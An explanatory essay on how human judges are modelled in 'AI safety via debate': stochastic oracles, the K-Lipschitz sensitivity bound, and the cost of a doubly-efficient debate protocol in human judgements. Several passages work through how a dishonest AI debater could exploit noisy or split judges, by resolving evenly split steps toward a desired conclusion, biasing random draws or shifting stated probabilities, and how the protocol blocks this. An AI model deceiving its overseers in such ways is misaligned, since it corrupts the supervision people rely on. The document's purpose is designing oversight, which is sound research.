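# Probabilistic and random models of the human judge in AI debate

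## Background: the judge in a debate, and what a judge's probability can mean

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate*. Their central claim was that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which they said only experiments could establish. If the claim holds, systems trained to win should end up honest, even on questions far beyond the judge's ability.

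Debate is a zero-sum game. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think decides the answer, not a full comparison of the two places.

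A numerical example shows how much this can help a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when the true count is 168. She must also say how many lie below 500. If she gives the correct answer, 95, her total implies 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73, so Bob challenges that half. She then splits that half, Bob again challenges the part with the false count, and after about ten halvings she is defending a false claim about a single number. A judge who can add and can test one number for primality can then decide the debate.

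Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. They replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) and outputs true or false. If both debaters play perfectly, a debate judged by H can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the debaters, H could settle only problems solvable in polynomial time. The judge in this theorem is weak, but it makes no errors, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's closing section.

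### The judge as an oracle

Later theory replaced H with an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. Formally, it is a function O: {0,1}^l → {0,1} that takes a question of l bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) made this change, and its companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the ability to count human work as the practical reason. Each query on the judge's side is one question to a real person. The debaters can also query the oracle, but they do so by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time.

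There is also a mathematical reason. Nobody can write human judgement down as an exact program. Some of the best-known theorems about how a weak checker can verify a powerful prover rely on an exact definition of the task, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems fail when the computation includes calls to a black box, such as human judgement. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again.

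A computation with oracle queries is a set of instructions in which some steps are routine and others are queries to the oracle. The paper's running example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search for studies, drop any with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so that step is an oracle query.

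The transcript records every step of a computation. For a computation of T steps, it is a string of T bits, one per step, and the last bit is the output. If the caffeine search turned up 60 studies, the transcript would list all 60 decisions about flaws, then the arithmetic, then the conclusion. A person checking it line by line would have to make 60 judgements, but the simplest debate protocol in the companion post needs at most one. The prover (the debater who makes and defends the claim) writes out the whole transcript, and the opponent points to one step it claims is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, and the prover wins if it is correct.

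Such a protocol works if it is complete and sound. Completeness with value c means that a prover with a true claim who plays honestly wins with probability at least c against any opponent. Soundness with value s means that a prover with a false claim wins with probability at most s against an honest opponent. The definition requires c to be above 1/2 and s below it. In the caffeine debate with a fixed oracle, c is 1 because every step of an honest transcript is correct, so the opponent has no error to point out. The value of s is 0 because a transcript that reaches the wrong conclusion must contain a wrong step, and an honest opponent who has followed the computation can find it.

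The fixed oracle is still standard in new work. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, although they motivate their protocol by the fuzziness of human judgement. They also prove a lower bound on the number of queries any protocol needs if it treats the judge purely as a black box, and conclude that theorists will have to relax that assumption to make much more progress.

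### Why fixed answers are a poor model of people

The most obvious problem is that people disagree. In slides for a talk on the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed "Human Judgement is Noisy" as the first challenge to the earlier theory. The slides present this as a premise and include no measurements of how often raters differ. The premise seems safe for a question like "does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?", but how often raters differ matters a lot to a protocol designer.

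A single rater's answers can vary too. Irving and colleagues cite work in which instructions to focus on knowledge rather than belief raised people's scores on science tests, and they note conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people reason worse. This indirect evidence suggests that the same person might answer differently if given different instructions. Irving and colleagues also propose reducing bad judging by taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which would help only if judges don't all answer alike.

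Some questions have no settled answer. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in 2019, on physics puzzles such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. They wanted puzzles with exactly one right answer, but while constructing arguments for the wrong answers, they found that several promising puzzles were underspecified and that someone could reasonably argue for a different answer. They wanted judges to be correct over 90 percent of the time, a target that still allowed some error.

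Disagreement among raters is a serious problem for the simple transcript protocol. Suppose three quarters of raters would call the flaw in a study clear. The prover has to write yes or no, and an honest prover who writes yes will lose a quarter of the time if the opponent challenges that step.

The damage on the dishonest side is worse. Irving and colleagues saw a version of it in 2018, when they asked how to debate a simulation with random steps. A dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step looked plausible while the final result was extremely improbable. Similarly, if raters split evenly on each of 20 studies, either answer is defensible for any one study, so a prover can resolve all 20 in favour of the desired conclusion. Actual raters would produce that exact pattern about once in a million tries, but the opponent can't identify any single step as wrong. Irving and colleagues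 left the problem open.

The repair in the 2023 paper begins with a stochastic oracle, which answers each question with a random draw that is yes with some fixed probability. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, make explicit that the draws are independent even when someone asks the same question twice. A real person may remember an earlier answer and repeat it, so the natural way to interpret a draw is as the answer of a new rater, picked at random from a large pool.

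(A judge with random answers is different from a judge who tosses coins to decide which parts of a debate to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must read, and find that for PSPACE problems such coin tossing brings no improvement.)

### Three meanings of "the judge's probability"

The statement "the judge thinks this is 75 percent likely" is ambiguous. The 75 percent could be an answer frequency, the share of yes answers if judges were asked the question many times. Anyone with enough raters can estimate this without asking them for probabilities. The number could also be a credence, the probability that one person says or thinks the claim has of being true. Or it could be a debater's probability that the judge would say yes, when the judge's answer is already fixed but the debater is unsure what it is.

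If raters must answer yes or no, and each says yes exactly when their credence is above one half, answer frequency can differ from credence.

| Raters' credences in "yes" | Average credence | Answer frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Three quarters certain of yes, one quarter certain of no | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Everyone at 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Everyone at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Six in ten at 0.55, four in ten at 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

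The poll is unanimous in the first row, though everyone has real doubts, and comes out at 0.75 in the second, though no one has any doubt. Between the third and fourth rows, a small drop in confidence moves the frequency from one extreme to the other. The last row is the most awkward for a designer, because a majority vote gives yes while the average credence gives no.

The table's assumption is a simplification, since some people with credence 0.75 might occasionally say no, which would pull the frequency below 1. But debate's first experiment did turn graded scores into all-or-nothing verdicts. The judge was a neural network that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit and gave each possible digit a score. Irving and colleagues awarded the win to the debater whose digit scored higher, regardless of the margin. In the same paper, they observe that noisy yes/no verdicts can stand in for a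 smooth score, and that it is unclear how to ask people for such scores directly.

A different example shows the debater's uncertainty. A prover breaks a claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. An opponent who has to put a probability on each being true can do no better than 0.9. A judge with fixed answers has an answer frequency of 1 on nine of the subclaims and 0 on the tenth, so none has a frequency of 0.9. But 0.9 is still a good estimate, because someone who picked a subclaim at random and bet against it at those odds would break even on average, winning 0.9 one time in ten and losing 0.1 the other nine times.

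This sort of ignorance can persist even when debaters have a great deal of computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number has a factor, but no known efficient method finds it. If the prover divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each contains no factor, both debaters know that some interval does contain one, but neither can tell which, even though the answer is not random.

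The main protocols give the judge's probability different meanings. In doubly-efficient debate, the protocol of the 2023 paper, it is an answer frequency. In the caffeine example, the prover states a probability of 3/4 that a human would say a study contains a clear flaw. If the opponent disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and the prover wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4. So the prover has to forecast how often raters will say yes, which can differ from how likely the flaw is. If every rater had credence 0.75 that the flaw exists and therefore said yes, a prover who reported 0.75 would lose, and the winning report would be 1.

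Prover-estimator debate instead uses a debater's uncertainty. The prover's opponent, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims, and the oracle stays deterministic.

Neither protocol has a human report a credence. The nearest thing is a suggestion in the 2018 paper for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. Debaters would state their confidence in each point, and the other side could attack a weak point only if the stated confidence was too high. Irving and colleagues did not say what would make a confidence too high, and the answer differs for each of the three meanings. They also warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

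### When a random computation has an answer

A computation with a stochastic oracle can output yes on one run and no on the next, even on the same input. It is usually said to decide a set of questions if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 whenever the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 whenever the right answer is no. The probability is over both the oracle's draws and any coins the computation tosses.

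The thresholds are arbitrary, but this does no harm, because repetition widens the gap between them. We can run the whole computation n times with fresh draws and take the majority output. If one run is right with probability 2/3, the majority of 3 runs is right with probability 0.74, and the majority of 11 with probability 0.88. By a standard bound, if one run is right with probability 1/2 + δ, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2nδ²). When one run is right with probability 2/3, this bound guarantees that the majority of 83 runs is right at least 99 percent of the time.

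The same method works on debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5 for debates with a stochastic oracle, and by the bound, reaching 99 percent then takes 231 repetitions. A narrow gap is therefore enough in theory but takes a lot of work in practice, because each repetition means running another debate and perhaps asking raters another batch of questions.

Repeating a computation makes its outcome more certain, even if the computation leans toward the wrong answer because most raters share a mistake. The 2023 paper covers computations that reach the correct answer with a constant advantage over guessing, and leaves open how to handle an oracle that is simply wrong on some questions.

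The number of runs needed grows like 1/δ² as δ shrinks. If 51 percent of judges say yes, a computation that asks one judge would need about 23,000 runs by the same bound. At exactly 50 percent, no number of runs is enough. The convention gives such a question no right answer, and a computation that outputs yes between 1/3 and 2/3 of the time on some input does not decide any set of questions that includes that input. In a doubly-efficient debate about an evenly split question, the prover can honestly report 0.5, the opponent can honestly accept it, and the verdict is equally likely to be yes or no.

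A designer can work around this by changing the question or by allowing a third answer. "Would roughly half of raters say yes?" can have a definite answer when the original question does not. If the frequency of yes answers is 0.5, the share among 100 raters falls between 0.35 and 0.65 more than 99 times in 100. The problem then moves to questions whose frequency is near 0.35 or 0.65, though those may matter less. As for a third answer, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. The companion post considers oracles that may return "I don't know", but it introduces them for questions that a debater can answer and a human can't, rather than for split opinion.

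A longer computation can still give a consistent answer when one of its steps is evenly split. Suppose a conclusion depends on three judgements with answer frequencies of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. If the instructions are to say yes when at least two of the three are yes, the output is yes with probability 0.95. If the instructions require all three, the probability drops to 0.45, and the output is close to an even split.

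## Measuring how errors in single judgements add up

Errors too small to notice in any one judgement can decide the outcome of a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that over T steps, changes of order 1/T in the oracle's probabilities can add up to a constant change in the probability of the final answer, meaning one that stays the same size as T grows, even though the individual errors shrink. Errors of 0.01 can do serious damage over 100 judgements, as can errors of 0.0001 over 10,000.

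Nobody can measure human opinion that finely at a reasonable cost. Estimating an answer frequency near one half to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 9,600 raters, and estimating it to within 0.0001 would take about 96 million. So a designer needs to know how strongly a given computation amplifies errors.

### The K-Lipschitz condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this amplification with a number K. Let M be the computation, x its input, O the oracle, and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′,

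sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where "sup" means the largest value over all inputs x, or over all questions z. (The paper has a strict inequality, which can't hold when the two oracles are identical.) The right-hand side takes the question on which the two oracles' answer frequencies differ most and multiplies that difference by K. The left-hand side is the largest resulting difference in the probability that the computation outputs yes. If K is 5 and the frequencies are off by at most 0.01 on every question, the final probability is off by at most 0.05.

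O′ could be a different pool of raters, an estimate from a small sample, or a debater's forecast of what raters would say. In the published 2024 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that any practical setup will have small errors of this kind. They say that if a computation isn't robust to these errors, trying to carry it out accurately is in some sense not meaningful, even with real human answers to every question.

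K depends on the judges as well as on the instructions. The same voting rule can have a small K when most raters agree and a larger K when they split evenly.

### Replacing one answer at a time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, without spelling out a proof, that every T-step computation is K-Lipschitz for some K of order T. To see why, suppose that a computation asks T questions and that O and O′ differ by at most ε on each. One version of the computation takes every answer from O. The next takes the first answer from O′ and the rest from O, the one after that takes the first two from O′, and so on until every answer comes from O′. Each of these T + 1 versions differs from the one before it only in the source of a single answer.

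Compare two neighbouring versions that differ at question i. Everything before question i follows the same distribution in both. Given what has happened so far, let a be the probability that the computation ends in yes if answer i is yes, and b the probability if answer i is no. Both a and b are the same in the two versions because all later answers come from O. Changing the source of answer i changes its chance of being yes by at most ε, so it changes the probability of ending in yes by at most ε|a − b|, which can't exceed ε. After T replacements the total change is at most Tε, so K is at most T. The argument works even if earlier answers determine which questions come later.

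Only judgements count towards T here, since routine steps don't consult the oracle. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which restates the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, also counts only oracle queries as time. A caffeine review with 60 judgements about flaws therefore has a K of at most 60, no matter how much arithmetic follows.

The influence of a single answer, |a − b|, is how much the conclusion depends on that answer at that point. The bound of T assumes that every answer has an influence of 1. In many computations, most answers have far less influence, so K is far below T.

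### Chains and majorities

One example is a chain of 100 judgements whose conclusion is yes only if all 100 answers are yes. If all raters would say yes to every question, the conclusion is certain to be yes. If each question's frequency of yes answers drops by 0.01, and the answers are independent, the probability of a yes conclusion falls to 0.99^100, or about 0.37. This change is about 63 times the error in each judgement. With an error of 0.001, the probability falls to about 0.905, a change of about 95 times the error. The ratio approaches 100 as the error shrinks, so K is 100, the largest value possible for 100 judgements.

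Small errors in single judgements can have little effect on a majority vote. Suppose the conclusion is the majority answer of 101 independent judgements, each yes with probability 0.75. The number of yes answers has a mean of 75.75 and a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.75 × 0.25), about 4.35. For the majority to be no, the number of yes answers would have to fall about 5.8 standard deviations below the mean. Even if the probability of yes in every judgement dropped by 0.1, the majority would be no only about once in a thousand runs.

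K is the largest ratio of change to error. By the normal approximation, a shift of about 0.32 gives the largest ratio. It lowers each frequency from 0.75 to 0.43 and the probability of a yes majority from almost 1 to about 0.08. Dividing this change of about 0.92 by 0.32 gives a K of about 2.9. With frequencies of 0.75, K stays below 4 however many judgements go into the vote.

If each answer is yes with probability 0.5, small errors matter more. One answer changes the result only if the other 100 split 50 to 50, which happens with probability 0.08. Adding up this influence over all 101 answers gives a slope of about 8, so an error of 0.01 in each judgement moves the final probability from 0.50 to 0.42. The slope is about 0.8√T for T judgements, so 10,001 judgements would give about 80. However, this shift does less harm because an evenly split vote has no right answer.

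Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the mean of a population's answers with the XOR of those answers, which is yes when an odd number of them are yes. Small errors hardly affect the mean, but changing a single answer always flips the XOR. We can turn the mean into a yes/no computation by picking one judgement at random and outputting its answer.

| Rule for the conclusion | Answer frequencies | K | Probability of yes, before and after an error of 0.01 in every judgement |
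|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 judgements, picked at random | All 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Majority of 101 | All 0.75 | 2.9 | Almost 1 → almost 1 |
| Majority of 101 | All 0.5 | 8 | 0.50 → 0.42 |
| All of 100 must be yes | All 1 | 100 | 1 → 0.37 |
| XOR of 100 | All 0 or 1, with an odd number of 1s | 100 | 1 → 0.57 |

An argument can withstand imprecise judging when many judgements bear on its conclusion and none is indispensable. But one wrong judgement can break an argument in which every step has to hold, as is the case for most careful deductive arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their paper on prover-estimator debate. They recommend suspicion towards arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise subclaims, and their protocol includes a related requirement, rho-stability.

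A designer can often make a chain less fragile by adding redundancy. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each link in the 100-step chain is the majority of three independent answers, each still with an error of 0.01, a link fails with probability 0.0003, and the conclusion holds 97 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. K falls from 100 to about 11, but the chain needs three times as many judgements.

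Chen and colleagues also measure fragility differently. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when any set of at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers changes. If a changed answer leads to a different follow-up question, a correct reply to the new question doesn't count as a further change. The 100-step chain isn't ε-robust at ε = 0.01, since one changed answer is enough to change its output. A majority vote in which 75 of 101 answers are yes keeps the same result after any 24 changes.

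For an oracle with fixed answers, robustness in this sense also limits K. If each answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the expected fraction of wrong answers is at most δ, so by Markov's inequality the fraction exceeds ε with probability at most δ/ε. K is therefore at most 1/ε. For example, if a plan's output stays the same when any tenth of its answers change, its K is at most 10. Chen and colleagues need robustness because their single prover has no opponent to point out errors. Their verifier would have to check every answer if a single wrong one could change the output, but it can spot-check a robust computation.

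### What K leaves out

K covers the worst case over all other oracles, including ones unlike any plausible pool of raters. If each answer in the 100-step chain is yes with probability 0.95, the conclusion is yes with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Small errors barely change this probability, since the local slope is about 0.6. Yet K is about 20, because the comparison includes an oracle that always answers yes. That oracle differs from the original by 0.05 on each judgement, but it raises the probability of a yes conclusion from 0.006 to 1.

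This matters because the number of human judgements grows with K² in the protocol that uses K. The proof for that protocol compares the true oracle only with oracles within 1/d of it, where d is 150K rounded up, so a designer would only need to show that the inequality holds for errors that small. For the chain at 0.95, K = 1 would be enough, which would cut the number of human judgements by a factor of about 400. The paper's definition also takes the worst case over inputs, while *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* fixes the input, so K has to hold only for the question under debate.

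The condition also assumes that all answers are independent, even repeated answers to the same question. Suppose the majority vote uses 101 answers to one question, with an answer frequency of 0.75. If each answer comes from a new rater, the result is almost certainly yes. If one randomly chosen rater gives the same answer all 101 times, the result is yes with probability 0.75. The final probabilities differ by about 0.25, but the answer frequency is the same in both cases, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and the inequality fails for every value of K.

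Dependence between answers can make a chain more reliable. Suppose a chain asks one question 100 times and needs a yes each time, and yes has frequency 0.99. Independent answers are all yes 37 percent of the time, while one person's repeated answer is yes 99 percent of the time. So a designer who wrongly assumes independence will be too confident in majority votes and too pessimistic about chains. The replacement argument also fails when answers are dependent, because changing one answer changes the others.

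The designer also has to know K before the debate starts, because the protocol fixes d at the outset, and d determines how accurate the prover's probabilities must be. If the designer's K is too low, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. If it is ten times too high, the debate needs a hundred times as many human judgements. The protocol needs fewer judgements than checking every step only if K grows more slowly than √T. K grows as fast as √T for majority votes on evenly split questions, and much faster for chains of near-certain steps.

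A correct K does protect against errors that all point the same way, which a debater might produce on purpose. Holland and colleagues analyse a prover that shifts every probability it reports by the same small amount. They show that if the shift is below 1/(16d) and the opponent is honest, the prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's probability of yes. This guarantee covers shifts of up to about 0.00014 for the majority vote with a K of 2.9, but only about 0.000004 for the chain of 100 certain judgements.

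### Bounding K for a written plan

The simplest upper bound on K is the number of judgements. A designer can get a tighter bound if the plan has separate parts that each use fresh answers. Suppose a conclusion requires ten findings, each decided by a majority vote of 101 judgements with frequencies of 0.75. The simplest bound is then 1,010. However, an error of ε in each judgement changes each finding's probability by at most 2.9ε, and combining the ten findings multiplies that change by at most 10, so K is at most 29. A direct calculation gives about 4.4.

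Direct calculation is easy when the questions are fixed in advance and a yes to any of them never makes the conclusion less likely. The worst error of a given size then moves the frequency of yes answers to every question in the same direction. The designer can estimate these frequencies from a pilot study, simulate the plan with all of them shifted up or down together by various amounts, and take the largest ratio of the change in the outcome to the size of the shift.

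The caffeine review is harder. Leaving out a flawed study can strengthen or weaken the conclusion, depending on what the study found. The worst error would be something like raters being slightly too lenient with studies that favour caffeine and slightly too harsh with the others. The designer would have to search for this worst case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't calculate K for this example.

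They also describe a version in which the prover writes the plan and a justification for it, and the instructions are to check that every step is clearly correct before carrying out the plan. This check is a chain whose length the prover chooses. A designer can limit that length, which limits K, but a long, honest justification will still be fragile because one misjudged step is enough to get it rejected.

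Instructions in free natural language make it hard to put an upper bound on K. Suppose the last step of the review is "weigh all of the above and decide whether the evidence is convincing". This is a single question to a judge, but its text contains the answers to the previous 60. Raters might say yes to a summary with 40 sound studies and no to the same summary with 39, and the wording doesn't limit how sharply their answers can change. There are 2^60 possible summaries, about a billion billion, so nobody can test them all, and testing a sample gives only a lower bound on K.

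The designer still has the bound from counting, which is 61 for this plan. An instruction like "look into anything that seems off" removes this bound too, unless the designer also sets a maximum number of questions.

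## Running a debate when the judge's answers are random

A designer with a written plan and an upper bound on its K can run the debate. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for a stochastic oracle, the prover predicts how raters would answer each question, and a random draw then picks the answer the debate continues with.

### One round of the debate

The prover claims that the computation outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and the opponent disputes this. Both sides know the plan, and both know d, which is 150K rounded up. They go through the computation one step at a time. Suppose they are working on the caffeine review, and the next step concerns a study that three quarters of raters would call clearly flawed. The round then goes like this:

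1. The prover states the probability that the answer is yes, given all the answers so far. An honest prover says 0.75.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's number. Suppose the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71.
3. The debaters add the numbers and drop the whole part, which turns 1.33 into 0.33.
4. The answer is yes if the result is at most the stated probability, and no otherwise. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the answer is yes, and the review drops the study.
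5. The opponent either accepts the round or stops the debate.

If the opponent accepts, the answer goes on the record and the next round begins. If the opponent stops the debate, the verifier (a simple procedure that polls the judges and announces the result) asks many human judges the question. The prover loses if the share of yes answers differs from the stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. If the opponent never stops the debate, the last answer on the record is the verdict, and no human has to answer a question.

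Routine steps such as arithmetic go through the same rounds, but their true probability is always 0 or 1. The verifier can settle a dispute about one of them by redoing the step.

The prover has to know the earlier answers before it can state the later probabilities, because a randomly drawn answer can change the next question. With a fixed oracle, it could write out the whole transcript at once.

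A debate that runs to the end simulates one run of the computation, with the prover's forecasts in place of real raters. The record will sometimes contain unpopular answers. For example, in a quarter of debates the review keeps the study that most raters would drop. The opponent can dispute only the stated probability, so it has no grounds to object when an unpopular answer comes up.

Having the prover report probabilities, and leaving the answers to random draws, fixes both problems that random answers cause in the simple transcript protocol. An honest prover can report 0.75 instead of having to write yes or no. A prover with 20 evenly split studies has to report 0.5 for each, so it can no longer settle all of them in favour of its conclusion.

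### Why neither side can bias the draw

If the numbers from 0 to 1 are arranged around a circle so that 1 meets 0, adding a number and dropping the whole part rotates the circle. For example, a dishonest debater who always supplies 0.99 turns it back by a hundredth. If the honest debater's number is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, it is still equally likely to fall anywhere after a rotation, so one honest number is enough to make the draw fair.

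This argument fails if the dishonest debater learns the honest number before choosing its own. If the honest number is 0.62, for example, the dishonest debater could choose 0.20, which makes the total 0.82 and changes the answer from yes to no. The protocol prevents this with cross-examination, which lets the parties question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Each debater gets its rival's number from a fresh copy of the rival that hasn't seen the debater's own number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is easy to arrange with language models, by running several copies of a model or removing earlier messages from its context.

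The prover must also state its probability before the draw. If it saw the draw first, it could move its report up or down by slightly less than the tolerance and so flip the result of any draw that landed close to the probability.

The honest debater's number also has to be unpredictable, and a language model told to pick a number at random may not manage that. It seems safer to use an outside source of randomness instead. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, gives code for a version where such a source is a fixed part of the protocol. In Irving's version the opponent also has to accept or reject the stated probability before the draw, while in the 2023 paper it sees the answer first. Seeing the answer helps the opponent very little, since it will almost always lose a dispute about an accurate probability.

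### The theorem and its proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol works for any set of questions that a K-Lipschitz computation decides. If the right answer is yes, an honest prover wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent. If the right answer is no, any prover wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest opponent. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps, the number of judgements the verifier needs grows like K², regardless of T, and each honest debater's running time grows like K²T log T.

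The proof treats a debate as an ordinary run of the computation with a slightly inaccurate oracle. Because the draw is fair, each answer on the record is yes with the probability the prover stated. Suppose every stated probability is within 1/d of the true answer frequency. Then the record has the same distribution as a run with another oracle O′, whose frequencies differ from those of O by less than 1/d. By the K-Lipschitz condition, the probability of a yes verdict changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

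An honest opponent catches larger errors by estimating each answer frequency itself and stopping the debate if the stated probability differs from its estimate by 1/(2d) or more. It bases each estimate on 192d² log(100T) predictions of what a rater would say. Each estimate is then off by 1/(8d) or more with probability at most 1/(50T), so the chance of any such error in T steps is at most 1/50.

If a stated probability is off by less than 3/(8d), the opponent will almost always accept it. If it is off by 3/(4d) or more, the opponent will almost always stop the debate, and the prover will almost always lose the poll. For errors in between, the opponent might do either. Either choice is harmless, because the prover loses the poll at least 49 times in 50 if the opponent stops the debate, and the error is still smaller than 1/d if it doesn't.

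We can now add up a dishonest prover's chances. The computation outputs yes with probability up to 1/3, or 50/150. Errors too small to dispute add 1/150. The proof allows another 6/150 for large errors that go uncaught, and 3/150 for debates that the opponent stops by mistake. The total is 60/150, or 2/5.

This sum also explains why d is 150K. A bound of 2/5 is 10/150 above 1/3. Sampling errors use up 9/150, which leaves at most 1/150 for the errors that nobody disputes.

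For a true claim, the honest prover starts with a probability of 2/3 and loses up to 1/150 because its estimates aren't exact. The proof multiplies the result by 49/50 to allow for a bad estimate somewhere in the debate, and by 49/50 again to allow for an unlucky poll. This gives about 0.634, slightly above the theorem's 3/5.

The opponent might also try to stop the debate at the moment that suits it best. The proof accounts for this by comparing the debate with a handicapped computation that changes one yes in 50 to a no at the end. A dispute about an accurate probability succeeds at most one time in 50, so whenever the opponent stops the debate, it gains no more than the handicap already allows for.

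### How many judgements one dispute takes

To settle a dispute, the verifier collects 192d² ln 100 answers to one question. For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, so the verifier collects about 20 million answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say only that the prover in the caffeine example wins if the raters' share is "sufficiently close" to its forecast of 3/4. At K = 1, this means a share between about 74.83 and 75.17 percent. If each rater needs five minutes to read the study, the poll takes around 830 years of full-time work, while one person could read all 60 studies in five hours.

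K may well be greater than 1 for the review. Counting the review's judgements shows that K is at most 60, but the work required grows quickly as K increases toward that bound.

| K | d | Tolerance | Judgements for one dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1/600 | 19.9 million |
| 2.9 (majority of 101, all frequencies 0.75) | 435 | 1/1,740 | 167 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1/6,000 | 2.0 billion |
| 60 (caffeine review, by counting) | 9,000 | 1/36,000 | 72 billion |

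The last row of the table comes to almost nine judgements for every person alive. The table covers only one debate, and raising the reliability from 3/5 to 99 percent can take 231 debates.

Human judgments are needed only when the opponent stops a debate, so two honest debaters can finish without any. But an opponent who is about to lose anyway risks nothing by stopping, so a designer shouldn't count on disputes being rare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues confine human judging to training. Once the trained system is in use, the debate still runs, but without humans, and users trust the prover's output unless the opponent objects.

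At K = 1, each honest debater also has to make about 38 million predictions per judgement, or 2.3 billion over 60 judgements. These predictions need no human time, and a model that can state an answer frequency directly wouldn't have to sample at all. Accuracy is a harder requirement, because an honest prover's estimate has to match the frequency among real raters to within 1/1,200, and making more predictions won't achieve that if the model is slightly wrong about the raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their theory may assume too much power for the debaters here, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

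A designer could instead poll a trained model of the raters, which could answer 20 million times at little cost. This would measure the model's answer frequency very precisely, but people might answer with a different frequency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a judge model trained on a limited number of human answers to be flawed.

### When a debate is cheaper than asking about every step

The obvious alternative to debate is to ask real raters all T questions. If only growth rates mattered, the debate would need fewer rater answers whenever K is well below the square root of T.

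The constants greatly affect whether a debate saves judgements. With the 2023 paper's sample size and K = 1, a debate needs fewer judgements than asking the judge for each one directly only if the computation contains more than 20 million of them. For a review with 60 studies, asking directly takes far fewer judgements.

### Which part of the cost is avoidable

The proof uses 20 million raters mostly because of how it is written, and a far smaller poll would be nearly as reliable. With 20 million raters and a true frequency of 0.75, the standard deviation of the sample share is about 0.0001, so the tolerance of 1/600 is about 17 standard deviations.

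The proof requires more answers from the judge than necessary, partly because it uses a version of the Chernoff bound in which the frequency in a sample of n answers differs from the true frequency by s or more with probability below 2e^(−s²n/3). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the same probability by 2e^(−2s²n), so a sixth as many answers are enough for the same guarantee.

The choice of d wastes more, because the proof allots only a tenth of its margin to undisputed errors, even though their share determines d and the size of the poll grows with d². The other nine tenths go to sampling errors, which a few more answers would make much rarer. If undisputed errors could take up half of the distance between 1/3 and 1/2, d would fall from 150K to 12K.

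The thresholds also allow for errors in the debaters' own estimates, so the poll has to be accurate to within 1/(8d). If the debaters knew the answer frequencies exactly, the verifier would only have to tell an accurate report from one that is off by 1/d, and an accuracy of 1/(2d) would be enough.

| Change (each row keeps the ones above it) | Judgements for one dispute at K = 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9 million |
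| Hoeffding's inequality | 3.3 million |
| d = 12 | 21,000 |
| Debaters who know the answer frequencies | 1,300 |

This is a rough calculation rather than a published theorem, and imperfect debaters would push the last number back up. With all three changes, a prover with a false claim could win with probability up to 0.44, so the designer would need about two and a half times as many repetitions as before. Even so, a research team could pay for 1,300 judgements, though that is far more than the 60 that the caffeine review needs without any debate.

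The growth with K² is harder to avoid when raters are split. If a shift of 1/(12K) in one frequency matters, the poll must be large enough to detect it, and detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers.

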